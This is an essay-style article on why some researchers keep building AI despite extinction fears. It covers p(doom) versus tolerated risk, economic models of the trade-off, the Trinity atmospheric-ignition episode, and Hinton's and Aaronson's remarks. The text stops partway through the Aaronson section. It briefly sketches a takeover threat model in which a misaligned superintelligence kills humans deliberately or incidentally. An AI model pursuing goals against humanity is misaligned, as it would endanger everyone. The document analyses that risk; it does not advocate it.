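# Researchers who accept extinction risk for the sake of discovery or wonder

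## What it means to accept a risk of extinction

Some scientists and engineers continue to develop artificial intelligence (AI) even though they believe it could kill every human being. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of this within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that the company did not yet have a plan to solve the problem, as Stanciuc reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026). Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic, was responding to the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a colleague who shared his fear and left the industry.

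The main worry is future AI systems. Hubinger, who works on alignment, called the risk from existing models low but said he feared later systems that improve themselves, according to Nairobi Law Monthly. The feared end point is superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Alignment is the attempt to make an AI system pursue what its makers or humanity intend. If it fails, a superintelligence might kill people deliberately, to stop them getting in its way, or incidentally, while pursuing something else. *They really do think AI might kill everyone*, by the software engineer Goedecke, compares the second case to builders paving over an anthill to lay a road. Writers on the subject also use a wider term, existential catastrophe, for extinction or any permanent loss of humanity's prospects or of its control over its future. This includes cases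 in which people survive but remain locked in a drastically inferior state, as *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) puts it.

Coxon said that researchers inside the AI companies see the hazard and carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. Other people in and around the field say or imply that what AI could bring is worth the danger. Some are motivated by curiosity and think a superintelligence could answer the deepest questions of science. Some hope it would end ageing in time to save people now alive, including themselves. Others, known as successionists, believe AI should inherit the world from humanity even if humans die out.

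### Two numbers

A person who accepts a risk of extinction for the sake of discovery or wonder holds two separate opinions. The first is a forecast, known in the field as p(doom), of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. The second is the tolerated risk, the highest probability of catastrophe that the person would accept in return for a stated benefit. New evidence about AI should change the forecast, but it need not change the tolerated risk, which depends on how much the person values the benefit and how bad they think the catastrophe would be.

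Suppose Anna's p(doom), the probability she gives to extinction if superintelligence is built, is 2%, and Ben's is 20%. Both value a future without superintelligence at 100 points and extinction at zero. Anna values a future in which superintelligence goes well at only 101 points. A 98% chance of 101 averages about 99, so she refuses to build it. Ben values that future at 133 points, and an 80% chance of 133 averages about 106, so he goes ahead. The highest risk each would accept, their tolerated risk, is about 1% for Anna (one minus 100/101) and about 25% for Ben (one minus 100/133). Someone who knew only their forecasts would have expected Anna to build it and Ben to refuse.

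Scoring extinction at zero is also an assumption, and successionists reject it. If Anna came to believe that a world of machines without people would still be worth 90 points, the risk she would tolerate would rise from 1% to 9%, even if her hopes for the human future stayed the same. If she valued that world at 100 points or more, she would accept any level of risk. Curiosity and the hope of escaping death instead raise the value of success.

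Economists have done the same kind of calculation with more realistic values. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of human extinction for each year of use. He set the growth rate high to give AI the benefit of the doubt, and he says he made up the risk figure to illustrate the trade-off. Given the same technology and forecast, how long society should run the AI depends largely on how fast extra income loses its value to people who already have plenty. If each doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's welfare (logarithmic utility, or a risk-aversion coefficient of 1), the best choice is to run the AI for 40 years, which raises consumption 55-fold with a one-in-three chance of extinction. If extra income loses its value somewhat faster (a coefficient of 2), the best choice is to stop after four and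 a half years, with consumption up by 57% and a 4% chance of extinction.

Jones measures the value of a year of life in years of consumption. For an average American he gets about six, based on $250,000 for the year of life and about $40,000 of yearly spending. Society should keep the AI running until that number rises to the ratio of yearly growth to yearly extinction risk, which is ten when growth is 10% and the risk is 1%. With logarithmic utility, people must become 55 times richer before that happens. With the higher coefficient, becoming 57% richer is enough. Small differences in forecasts can matter a great deal. When Jones raises the risk to 2% a year, the ratio falls to five. A year of life is already worth more than that, so society should switch the AI off at once under either assumption about welfare.

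With the coefficient at 2, welfare in Jones's units is 6 today and could never exceed 7, even with infinite consumption. By the rule that Anna and Ben follow, no amount of wealth could then justify a risk above one in seven. Jones points out that longer lives could justify a higher risk, because years of life gained and lost are in the same units.

Growiec and Prettner explicitly distinguish the probability of extinction, p(doom), from the maximum probability worth accepting. They decline to forecast the first and ask how much risk a benevolent planner would tolerate in exchange for faster growth. Under what they consider realistic risk aversion, the planner may prefer not to develop the technology at all unless the extinction risk can be reduced to zero. They also remark that the heads of leading AI companies have mentioned p(doom) estimates of roughly 10–25% and have not changed course.

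### What a p(doom) refers to

Comparing the two numbers is harder than the example of Anna and Ben suggests, because people use p(doom) for different events. Hubinger's figure is for the death of all humans within ten years. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which could mean something much less severe than extinction. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* puts his figure beside Hubinger's. The article also reasonably notes that 10% can be a researcher's shorthand for enormous uncertainty, although almost nobody would accept such odds from a plane or a drug.

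Growiec and Prettner break the estimate into four steps. Let *p₁* be the probability that an AI able to do all economically valuable work arrives, *p₂* that it then takes over the important decisions, *p₃* that its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start, and *p₄* that its goals begin well but go wrong later and nobody can correct them. Then

p(doom) = *p₁p₂p₃* + *p₁p₂*(1 − *p₃*)*p₄*.

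Someone who knows nothing and gives every step a probability of one half gets a 19% chance of catastrophe. Someone who is certain that such an AI will arrive, but puts takeover and early misalignment at 30% each and later failure at 50%, gets about 20%. But a person deciding whether to build the AI needs the probability of catastrophe given that it exists, which is 37.5% for the first person and still about 20% for the second. If both would tolerate a risk of up to 30%, the first would refuse to build it and the second would proceed.

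Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, wrote that he might accept a risk of extinction as high as 2% in exchange for the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He calls this limit his Faust parameter, and some readers mistook it for his p(doom), the probability he assigns to catastrophe. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, he corrected them and forecast a probability, also about 2%, that the race to build generative AI would play a central causal role in human extinction. In a later post, *On being wrong about AI*, he put the probability of an existential catastrophe that involves AI in some way much higher. The 2% forecast, like anyone's p(doom), is imprecise, and he joked in the later post that he had reached it by taking the geometric mean of the 50% his most worried friends would consider sane and the 0.1% his other friends might.

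### Going on without accepting

Many people build AI without trading a risk of extinction for discovery or long life. Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of modern AI, thinks the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe is effectively zero, and someone who believes that sees no risk to accept. They may be badly wrong. Field (2025) surveyed AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found that those least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe, so some low estimates probably reflect little familiarity with the arguments. But that is a mistake about how likely catastrophe is, and the way to answer it is to argue about the probability.

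In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives AI a "double-digit" probability of destroying the entire future of the human species and announces that he is joining a company that builds it. He denies that the medical and economic benefits justify the present level of risk. The only viable justification he sees for trying to develop superintelligence is that someone else may develop it anyway, and he would support enforced restraint on everyone. His p(doom) is far above the risk he would tolerate, so his decision to take the job doesn't show how much risk he considers acceptable.

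People's conduct is generally a poor guide to their values. AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) argues that people with ordinary values can have reason to deploy a system they know to be dangerous, because the expected harm to them from the added risk can be small compared with what they gain, and because refusing achieves little if others go ahead.

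Daniel_Eth (2023), in *Given Extinction Worries, Why Don't AI Researchers Quit?*, lists seven motives, which help to show how the three reasons relate to others. They appear below in their original order. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across the whole range of mental tasks.

| Reason for staying | How the researcher regards the risk |
|---|---|
| Their own research isn't risky | They think they add nothing to it |
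| AGI is inevitable and likelier to go well with them involved | They expect to lower it |
| AGI is far enough away to keep working for now | They put the question off |
| Commitment to science for science's sake | They accept it for knowledge |
| The benefits of AGI outweigh even the risk of extinction | They accept it for those benefits |
| Advancing AI reduces other catastrophic risks by more | They expect the total risk to fall |
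| AGI is worth it even if it causes extinction | They do not count extinction as a decisive loss |

Curiosity matches the entry on science, and succession matches the last one. The hope of escaping death belongs under the benefits of AGI, which also include wealth and medicine generally. The other four entries involve no willingness to trade human survival for something else. One of them may cover most of the profession. A commenter on the post said that "AI researcher" is about as loose a term as "energy researcher" would be if it covered both people who build solar panels and people who extract oil, and that the solar panel builders could warn about the oil extractors without hypocrisy. Daniel_Eth offers the list as an explanation and doesn't say how common each reason is. One person can also hold several of these reasons at once, and a researcher who loves the science may well mention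 only the reason about a competitor.

### What different kinds of evidence can bear

What people do reveals little about whether they accept extinction risk for the sake of some reward. The evidence that anyone does has to come mainly from what people have said, and some statements are much better evidence than others.

Signed writing is the best evidence because the author chose the words and could state the conditions, and a reader can check the whole passage. Carlsmith's essay carries weight for that reason, even though he showed it to Anthropic's communications staff before publishing. Readers can still doubt that an author means what they wrote. Axios reported that many people took Hubinger's post, published weeks before Anthropic's planned sale of shares to the public, for a blunder or fear marketing. Goedecke replies that people in this circle have published the same belief since at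 least 2008, long before there was a product to advertise. That is a good answer to the charge that the fear as a whole is a sales pitch, but it doesn't show that any one speaker is sincere, and it concerns only p(doom).

Recorded interviews preserve exact words too, and an interviewer can press for detail, but people answer on the spot. In a 2009 podcast, Aaronson said that human-level AI might, for all he knew, be thousands of years away. Critics were still quoting this against him in 2023, and he says he knew at the time that he had performed badly. An offhand remark about accepting extinction also deserves caution, unless the speaker has repeated it in writing or stood by it when challenged.

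Readers of an anonymous remark depend on the journalist for its wording, its setting and the speaker's standing. People may speak more frankly when nobody can identify them, but an anonymous remark shows at most that someone in the industry talks this way. Readers cannot ask the speaker what they meant or tell whether two reports describe the same person.

Second-hand accounts are even weaker evidence. In the comments under Daniel_Eth's post, the psychologist Geoffrey Miller wrote that a "significant minority" of AI researchers regard human extinction in favour of AI as a benefit. When another reader asked for a source, Miller pointed to the few examples Daniel_Eth had given and to people he had met on Twitter. A third commenter agreed with Miller, but admitted to taking such posts for jokes at first and still hoping they were satire. The exchange is decent evidence that people were saying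 these things online in 2023, but it doesn't show what share of AI researchers believe them.

Estimating how many researchers accept a risk of extinction requires surveys, but these have mostly measured how likely respondents think extinction is. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked a Harvard audience about the probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The median answer was 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers who answered nearly the same question in 2023. The audience had chosen to attend a talk on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Kestin and Soares had told them to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. The result can evidently depend heavily on who answers and what they are told to assume. Also, a researcher who answers 5% may consider that risk intolerable or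 well worth taking. To find out which, an interviewer would have to name a benefit and ask for the highest probability of catastrophe the researcher would accept to get it.

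## The Trinity test and the fear of igniting the atmosphere

During the Second World War, some scientists on the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme to build an atomic bomb, asked whether the first explosion could set fire to the Earth's atmosphere. According to a magazine article published in 1959, Arthur Compton, a Nobel laureate in physics and one of the project's leaders, was willing to go ahead if the chance of this was less than about three in a million. The evidence for that number is weak, and most of the physicists concerned thought they were not taking a gamble at all. Some writers on AI still return to the episode because it looks like a case of scientists knowingly gambling with everyone's lives.

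### From Berkeley to New Mexico

In 1942 about eight physicists met at Berkeley, California, to study how to make an atomic bomb. It would draw its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei such as uranium. One of them, Edward Teller, was already thinking about a larger weapon, in which the heat of a fission bomb would make nuclei of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, join together, or fuse, and release far more energy. Teller asked what an atomic bomb would do to the air if it could ignite a vessel of deuterium. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can also fuse and release energy.

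Hans Bethe, another member of the group, described what happened next in a 1991 interview, which the science journalist John Horgan printed in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to become head of the Los Alamos laboratory, called it "a terrible possibility" and went to tell Compton, who directed the project's Chicago laboratory. They talked at Compton's holiday house on a lake in Michigan. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) dates this meeting to the summer of 1942, which fits Bethe's account. Philip Ball's Nautilus article, *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, puts it a year later, probably by mistake. According to Compton's memoir, he and Oppenheimer concluded that they needed more experiments to confirm that the air would not burn. They kept working on the bomb in the meantime because they feared that Germany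 was building one too.

Bethe, who had worked out the main fusion reactions in the Sun three years earlier, checked Teller's calculation and found unjustified assumptions in it. He concluded the reaction was "incredibly unlikely". By his account, Teller soon agreed, and so did Oppenheimer when he got back from Michigan. At Los Alamos, where Bethe led the theoretical division, Teller then gave the problem to Emil Konopinski, who did a much more detailed calculation and reached the same answer.

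Bethe told this story nearly fifty years later, and he may have made the matter sound more settled than it was. In October 1945, Teller wrote to Enrico Fermi, another physicist on the project, that there was not "the remotest possibility" of a hydrogen bomb igniting the atmosphere. But he added that the risk had been greater at the first atomic test, because the physicists had then been extrapolating further from known facts. Teller wanted to build the hydrogen bomb, so it suited him to make the earlier test look riskier. He was right about the evidence, though. Wiescher and Langanke point out that nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists could not strictly rule out ignition.

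The first atomic bomb exploded in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945, in a test that Oppenheimer had named Trinity. According to Bethe, in Horgan's transcript, Fermi offered beforehand to take bets on whether the bomb would set the atmosphere on fire. Bethe said that Fermi didn't believe in the danger and wanted to relieve the tension. He thought that "maybe a few people took that bet". Nobody could have lived to collect on a bet for ignition, and the wager doesn't show what odds Fermi or the others really gave.

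James Conant, one of the project's senior administrators, recalled that a few minutes before the explosion, people had joked about it igniting the atmosphere. When the flash was much bigger and longer than he expected, he thought for an instant that this had happened. Bethe said that thought never occurred to him. He worried instead that the initiator, a part of the bomb he had helped design, would fail and that nothing much would happen.

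### Why the air does not burn

For a nuclear fire to spread through air, the burning part must produce energy faster than it loses it. Nitrogen nuclei carry positive charges and repel each other, so they seldom fuse unless they collide at enormous speed. When two fuse, they tend to break up at once into different nuclei, such as magnesium and an alpha particle (a helium nucleus), and release up to 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV) of energy. The fragments hit other nuclei and heat them, which could cause more fusion. But the hot nuclei also pass energy to the electrons around them, which give off X-rays as they swerve past nuclei. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so their energy escapes instead of sustaining the fire.

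Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller worked through this balance in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, a classified Los Alamos report usually called LA-602. It is dated 14 August 1946, thirteen months after the test, so nobody can have relied on it in July 1945. Bethe recalled that Konopinski had finished his calculations before the test, and the 1946 version is probably close to them. Still, the three men wrote it knowing that five atomic explosions had not ignited the atmosphere.

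They compared gains and losses with what they called a safety factor:

safety factor = energy lost by radiation per second ÷ energy gained from fusion per second.

If the ratio of energy lost to energy gained is above one, the hot air cools and the fire dies. The three men deliberately exaggerated the danger where they were unsure of the physics. They assumed that any two nitrogen nuclei that touched would react, and that every reaction would release the full 17.7 MeV. In one version of the calculation, they ignored electrical repulsion, which suppresses fusion at lower energies. The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature.

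The safety factor shrank as the temperature rose, which they called the "only disquieting feature" of their result. The historian Alex Wellerstein, in a comment that Horgan (2023) added to *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis*, gives its lowest value as about 1.6. If fusion had produced 60% more energy than they assumed, the margin would have vanished. But this minimum occurred at roughly 10 MeV, or more than 100 billion degrees. A nuclear explosion heats the air to a few million degrees, according to Wiescher and Langanke.

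The bomb would also have to be enormous. Fast particles escape a small hot region before they can heat it, so the three physicists considered a sphere of air 57 metres in radius. To bring it to 10 MeV, a bomb would have to burn about 1.5 million kilograms of fissile material, even if all the energy went into heating the air. They thought at most 1% would. By their figures, one kilogram yields about as much energy as the whole Trinity explosion. A hydrogen bomb might be more dangerous, they wrote, because less of its energy turns straight into radiation. Even then, a large enough fireball would start to cool itself, because X-rays would hit hot electrons on their way out and carry off still more energy through a form of Compton scattering.

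Konopinski, Marvin and Teller were more hesitant on the last page of LA-602. They concluded that it was "unreasonable to expect" the nitrogen reaction to spread, and that unlimited spread was even less likely. But they conceded a remote chance that "some other less simple mode of burning" might sustain itself. They also warned that even a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might cause a worldwide catastrophe through shock and radioactive contamination. Because their argument was complex and had no satisfactory experimental basis, they called further work on the subject "highly desirable".

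Other physicists did that work. In the early 1950s Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure nitrogen fusion. One of the experimenters, Alexander Zucker, later said that nobody had told his team directly why the data mattered. Wiescher and Langanke report that the measured probability of fusion was lower than the value assumed in 1946. Wellerstein writes that in 1951, before the first hydrogen bomb test, Teller had the physicist Gregory Breit and his group redo the analysis from first principles, and they got essentially the same result.

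The most thorough check came in the 1970s from the Livermore weapons laboratory. Its director reported the results in a letter to the government, Batzel (1975), *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe*. His staff simulated an explosion of 375 megatons, nearly 19,000 times as powerful as Trinity, in air they assumed to be far more reactive than real air. The reactions stopped after adding less than 2.5% to the bomb's energy. They also simulated a sea with more than 100 times the real concentration of deuterium, which did not ignite either. Batzel called ignition of the air or the sea "completely impossible", and on this evidence he was right.

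### Three in a million

Almost nobody outside the weapons laboratories associated a specific probability with the end of the world until 8 March 1959, when *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement, published an article by the novelist Pearl Buck based on an interview with Compton. According to Buck, Compton had decided not to go ahead if the chance of a global catastrophe was more than three in a million, and calculation then showed it to be slightly less. The physicist Adrian Kent (2003) traced the figure to this article in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*. Horgan gives the odds as one in three million, which is nine times smaller, but Kent and Ball both give three in a million, and Kent cites the pages of the original article.

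It is unclear which calculation Buck meant. Kent observes that LA-602 contains no estimate of the probability of catastrophe and no basis for deriving one. The physicists had compared two rates of energy flow, and a safety factor, whether 1.6 or 1,000, cannot be converted into a number of chances in a million. In Nautilus, Ball also questions how much of the interview took place, because many of the words Buck attributed to Compton appear almost verbatim in Compton's 1956 memoir.

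After another physicist revived the story in 1975, Bethe replied in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton. "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities," he wrote, "it is simply impossible." But when Kent approached him through an intermediary in 2000, Bethe suggested instead that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head", and said that it was "far, far too large". Bethe had no part in the interview, and both explanations look like guesses.

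Kent thinks Compton probably did say it. If Buck had misquoted him, Compton could easily have said so, and he would have wanted to after being accused in print of gambling with the future of humanity. As far as Kent knows, he never did, although he lived for another three years. This argument is reasonable but not very strong. Kent also notes that no controversy followed the article, so Compton may never have felt any pressure to correct it. Even if Compton did give Buck the figure, he did so fourteen years after the test, and he may have been putting a number on a vague memory of having been reassured.

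According to the same article, Compton also told Buck that it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending the human race. Taken literally, this means he would accept no risk at all, even to avoid losing the war. That conflicts with accepting a risk of three in a million, unless he considered that risk too small to count.

Bethe's denials also need careful reading, because they grew firmer over the years. According to Time magazine, he told a Senate committee soon after the war that it seemed "extremely unlikely" that atomic bombs could ignite the air or the sea. Thirty years later he said that there had been "no chance whatever". Wellerstein suspects that by then Bethe was sick of the subject and was playing down how concerned people had been in 1945. Daniel Ellsberg argued in *The Doomsday Machine* that the scientists had been more worried than they later admitted.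 Wellerstein doesn't accept his whole case, but credits him with showing that the idea was not so easy to dismiss at the time. Bethe was right about the physics from the start, but he had better grounds for certainty in 1976 than in 1945.

### When the calculation may be wrong

A calculation which shows that something is impossible still leaves the chance that somebody has made a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned this into a formula. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the event that the safety argument is sound. Then

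P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*).

The first term is the chance that the argument is sound and the catastrophe happens anyway. The second is the chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens. A safety report normally gives only P(*X* | *A*), the risk if its argument is sound.

Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed and, if it is, a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe. The risk from a flawed argument is then one in a million, so the total risk is about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of error. Ord and colleagues think one in a thousand may be too low for the chance that such an argument is flawed. They cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all papers received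 as much scrutiny as those in the top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted.

The same sum shows why no calculation of energy losses could have established that the risk was below Compton's limit. Bethe's answer amounts to P(*X* | *A*) = 0, which removes only the first term. If someone in 1945 had given the argument a 1% chance of containing a serious flaw, and ignition a one in a thousand chance if it did, the total would have been ten in a million, more than three times the limit. With a 0.1% chance of a flaw, it would have been one in a million, and the test could have gone ahead. These inputs are invented. Nobody in 1945 had a reliable way to choose between them, so the decision would have depended on how far Compton trusted his colleagues' work.

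This argument is easy to take too far. The larger the safety margin, the less likely any particular mistake is to lead to disaster. On the 1946 figures, the dangerous temperature was out of reach by a factor of more than a million in energy, so most errors a physicist might have made would not have changed the conclusion. That should make P(*X* | not *A*) very small, perhaps far smaller than one in a thousand. The errors to worry about were those that would have made the whole calculation irrelevant, such as overlooking a "less simple mode of burning", which Konopinski, Marvin and Teller could not exclude.

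Nuclear weapons designers made a mistake of roughly this type nine years after Trinity. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, codenamed Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons, but it was 15. Nielsen (2026) explains in *Which Future?*, an essay on the risks of superintelligence, that they knew one form of lithium in the fuel, lithium-6, would contribute to the explosion but wrongly thought the other, lithium-7, would be inert. The lithium-7 quickly turned into tritium, an excellent fusion fuel. Fallout reached inhabited parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died. President Eisenhower admitted that the explosion had surprised the scientists, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Experiment in Annihilation*.

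Ord and colleagues distinguish errors of theory, modelling and arithmetic, and they class Bravo as a modelling error. The designers understood the underlying physics but left out an important reaction. Pessimistic assumptions do little to protect against this kind of error. LA-602 exaggerated every quantity known to be uncertain, but nobody can exaggerate the effect of a process they haven't thought of. If the Bravo team had assumed that lithium-6 was twice as reactive as it was, they would still have been wrong about lithium-7.

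Bravo is good evidence that first-rate physicists can overlook something important even when they know the stakes are high, but it is much weaker evidence that Trinity was dangerous. The Bravo designers were off by a factor of two and a half, in a device they had built to produce fusion. For Trinity to ignite the atmosphere, its physicists would have had to be off by a factor of a million or more, or to have missed an entirely different way for air to burn. Nielsen writes that he is glad it was the lithium reaction the physicists got wrong, not the nitrogen calculation.

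One objection to the formula is that a flawed argument might just as well have overstated the danger as understated it. Ord and colleagues accept this in general, but when a report puts the risk at almost zero, the true figure can be only slightly lower and could be much higher. Another objection is that the reasoning would rule out every action, since no argument is certain to be sound and even dropping a pencil might destroy the world in some unknown way. They reply that nobody has a plausible mechanism for the pencil, so *not* dropping it is just as likely to be fatal and the two possibilities cancel out. Teller's question needed an answer because he did have a plausible mechanism.

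As a practical remedy, they suggest using more than one independent argument, because it is unlikely that all of them are flawed. The case against ignition eventually had several. One was the balance between fusion and radiation, and another was that no bomb could heat enough air. A third came from astronomy. Batzel pointed out that nobody had ever seen signs of unusually fast nitrogen burning in stars, even though stars are much hotter and have had billions of years to show it. Bethe had made a similar comparison for hydrogen, and so for the sea, in March 1946. He calculated that a star at 20 million degrees takes billions of years to use up its hydrogen, and that the reaction would have to be at least 10¹⁷ times faster to cause an explosion.

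They also recommend that one team try to assess the risk objectively while another, as devil's advocate, tries to show that the project is dangerous, and that each criticise the other's work. Something like this happened unplanned at Berkeley. Teller raised the alarm, Bethe examined it and found it unconvincing, and Teller later asked other physicists to check the answer again. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, uses the space shuttle *Challenger* to show what can happen when the people in charge don't want to hear a warning. Before it exploded in 1986, engineers warned that cold weather could make its seals fail, and managers overruled them. NASA's managers were aiming for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000 per launch, while the engineers whom Richard Feynman asked afterwards put the real figure at about 1 in 100.

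Price's rule is that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit for risks to the whole species. Compton's reported threshold, three in a million, was thirty times higher. With roughly 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, that chance of killing everyone works out at an average of about 7,000 deaths, not counting future generations. A general in 1945 might well have accepted that many deaths to end the war, but a laboratory would never get permission to kill that many people for a physics experiment.

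### What the physicists were trading

The Trinity test is weak evidence of how much extinction risk scientists will accept, because hardly any of the physicists there believed there was any. Bethe put the chance of igniting the atmosphere at zero, so he could have watched the test with a clear conscience even if he would have refused a one-in-a-trillion risk. The same is true of Fermi. LeCun's position on AI is similar, although Bethe had a calculation that others could check. Compton is the only one of the physicists who reportedly would have accepted some risk.

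Compton and Oppenheimer pressed on in 1942, despite the possible risk, because they were afraid that Hitler would get the bomb first. Bethe thought the hydrogen bomb "a terrible thing" but worked on it anyway, Ball writes, because he assumed that German scientists would have had the same idea. Germany had surrendered by the time of the test, which removed this reason, but the United States was still at war with Japan. Curiosity certainly motivated scientists at Los Alamos too, and Oppenheimer later spoke of the pull of a "technically sweet" problem. But nobody in these accounts argues that what physics could learn from the explosion would be worth a chance of burning the atmosphere.

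Hitler was the only person in the story who linked the danger to curiosity. His armaments minister, Albert Speer, wrote in 1970 that he had asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether a chain reaction might continue without limit and got no clear answer. According to Speer, Hitler was unhappy at the idea of ruling a burning planet, and sometimes joked that scientists in their "unworldly urge to lay bare all the secrets under heaven" might set fire to the globe. Ball stresses that this fear was not why Germany failed to build a bomb. Its scientists doubted they could finish one in time to affect the war.

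In March 1946, as the United States prepared to set off atomic bombs at Bikini, at least one of them underwater, the physicist Percy Bridgman wrote to Bethe to ask whether the sea might ignite. Bridgman, a Nobel laureate who worked on high pressures, admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, but he objected to taking such a risk in peacetime. To an outsider, he wrote, the case for running "even the slightest risk of such a colossal catastrophe" looked very weak. He also cared a great deal about scientific freedom, which made him more cautious about the test. If the public ever learned that physicists had tested the bombs on the basis of a flimsy argument, he thought, it might turn against research altogether and suppress it.

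The parallel with AI is also weaker than it first appears. At Los Alamos, the people who best understood the danger could compare the energy released by the reaction they feared with the energy it would lose, and they found that it would go out. Nobody can do an equivalent calculation for a superintelligence. Experts are also divided about AI, whereas the nuclear physicists agreed after the first few weeks. Price says many of the field's leading scientists are worried, and the probabilities they give are "very far from tiny". Hubinger's figure of more than 10% is over 30,000 times Compton's limit.

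If Buck's article is accurate, a physicist who feared a Nazi victory would still not have accepted a risk of more than three in a million of ending the world. Aaronson's Faust parameter, the risk he would accept for knowledge alone, is as high as 2%, more than 6,000 times that limit.

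## Curiosity as a reason to go ahead

Robert Oppenheimer described how an elegant idea can carry scientists past their own objections. In April 1954, the Atomic Energy Commission held a hearing on whether he should keep his security clearance, partly because he had opposed building the hydrogen bomb. On 13 April, the date given by Polenberg (2002), in *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, he said of a design for the bomb that people who come across something "technically sweet" build it first, and leave the debate about its use until it has worked.

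Oppenheimer had at first firmly opposed the hydrogen bomb. In 1949 he chaired the committee of scientists that advised the Atomic Energy Commission, and he signed a statement that such a bomb "should never be produced". In the extracts printed in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, questioners read this statement back to him, and he replied that the committee had never meant its opposition to be permanent. Nobody knew how to make the bomb in 1949, and another witness, in Atomic Archive's *Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, recalled that the existing plan looked less and less promising until early 1951. Then Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a design that would work, and Oppenheimer stopped objecting.

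He was describing how scientists behave, and he had an interest in making his change of mind look technical. He didn't say that the new design had answered the objection that the weapon was too terrible to build, and finding a way to build it didn't make it less terrible. He also said nothing about risking human extinction to learn something, so the remark is evidence only of the temptation.

The physicist Freeman Dyson admitted to the same attraction in the documentary *The Day After Trinity* (1981). In the late 1950s he had worked on a spacecraft to be propelled by atomic explosions. According to a transcription on the quotation site WIST, he called the glitter of nuclear weapons "irresistible if you come to them as a scientist", but went on to blame this "technical arrogance" for many of the world's troubles. Theodore Taylor, who led the spacecraft project and had earlier designed bombs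 at Los Alamos, spoke of "intense exhilaration" and a "sense of personal power". Sheff writes in *Theodore B. Taylor* that Taylor was frustrated to find that his largest bomb would destroy most of Moscow but not all of it.

Taylor already knew what the bomb would do and wanted it to do more, so curiosity doesn't explain that frustration. Both men describe the pleasure of commanding enormous forces. That pleasure can feel like curiosity, but it doesn't stop once the question is answered.

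### Hinton at the Royal Society

The best-known admission of this kind about AI comes from Geoffrey Hinton, a leading developer of the neural networks behind today's systems. *The Doomsday Invention* (Khatchadourian, 2015), a New Yorker profile of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, describes a conversation between the two men in a small crowd of researchers, after Hinton, then at Google, had given the keynote at a Royal Society conference in London. Hinton said that he didn't expect real AI before 2070 and that he was in the camp that is "hopeless", because political systems would use it to terrorise people. Bostrom asked why he was doing the research, then. Hinton replied that he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

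Hinton had just predicted political terror when he said this, and he expected the technology to arrive when he would have been 122, but people often quote him as if he had accepted a risk of extinction out of curiosity. He said only later, when Khatchadourian asked whether people could control an AI, that less intelligent things have a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones. Khatchadourian made the comparison with Oppenheimer, although it is hard to believe that Hinton chose the word "sweet" by chance. Hinton made the remark with an awkward smile and did not try to defend it. It reads as an honest admission that the usual arguments were not what motivated him.

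Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He said he had once thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. He also said that part of him regretted his life's work, though he consoled himself with the excuse that somebody else would have done it. By the end of 2024 he put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within three decades at 10% to 20%. In October 2025 he signed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there was strong public support for it and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely.

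In 2015 he had mentioned one exception to the rule that the less intelligent don't control the more intelligent: a baby can control its mother, because of "biological hardwiring". Ten years later this was his main hope, and he was urging researchers to give AI something like maternal instincts. None of this shows that discovery appealed to him less. He could indulge his curiosity at little apparent risk only while he thought the danger was remote. He has never said what risk he would have accepted for discovery alone.

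### Aaronson's Faust parameter

Scott Aaronson proposed his number in a February 2023 blog post, *Should GPT exist?* He was working at OpenAI at the time, designing a way to mark AI-generated text so that others could detect it. Microsoft's new chatbot had just declared its love for a reporter, and people were writing to Aaronson that OpenAI was gambling with humanity's future. He asked himself why he still wanted such systems to exist, and decided that a central part of the answer was "curiosity and wonder".

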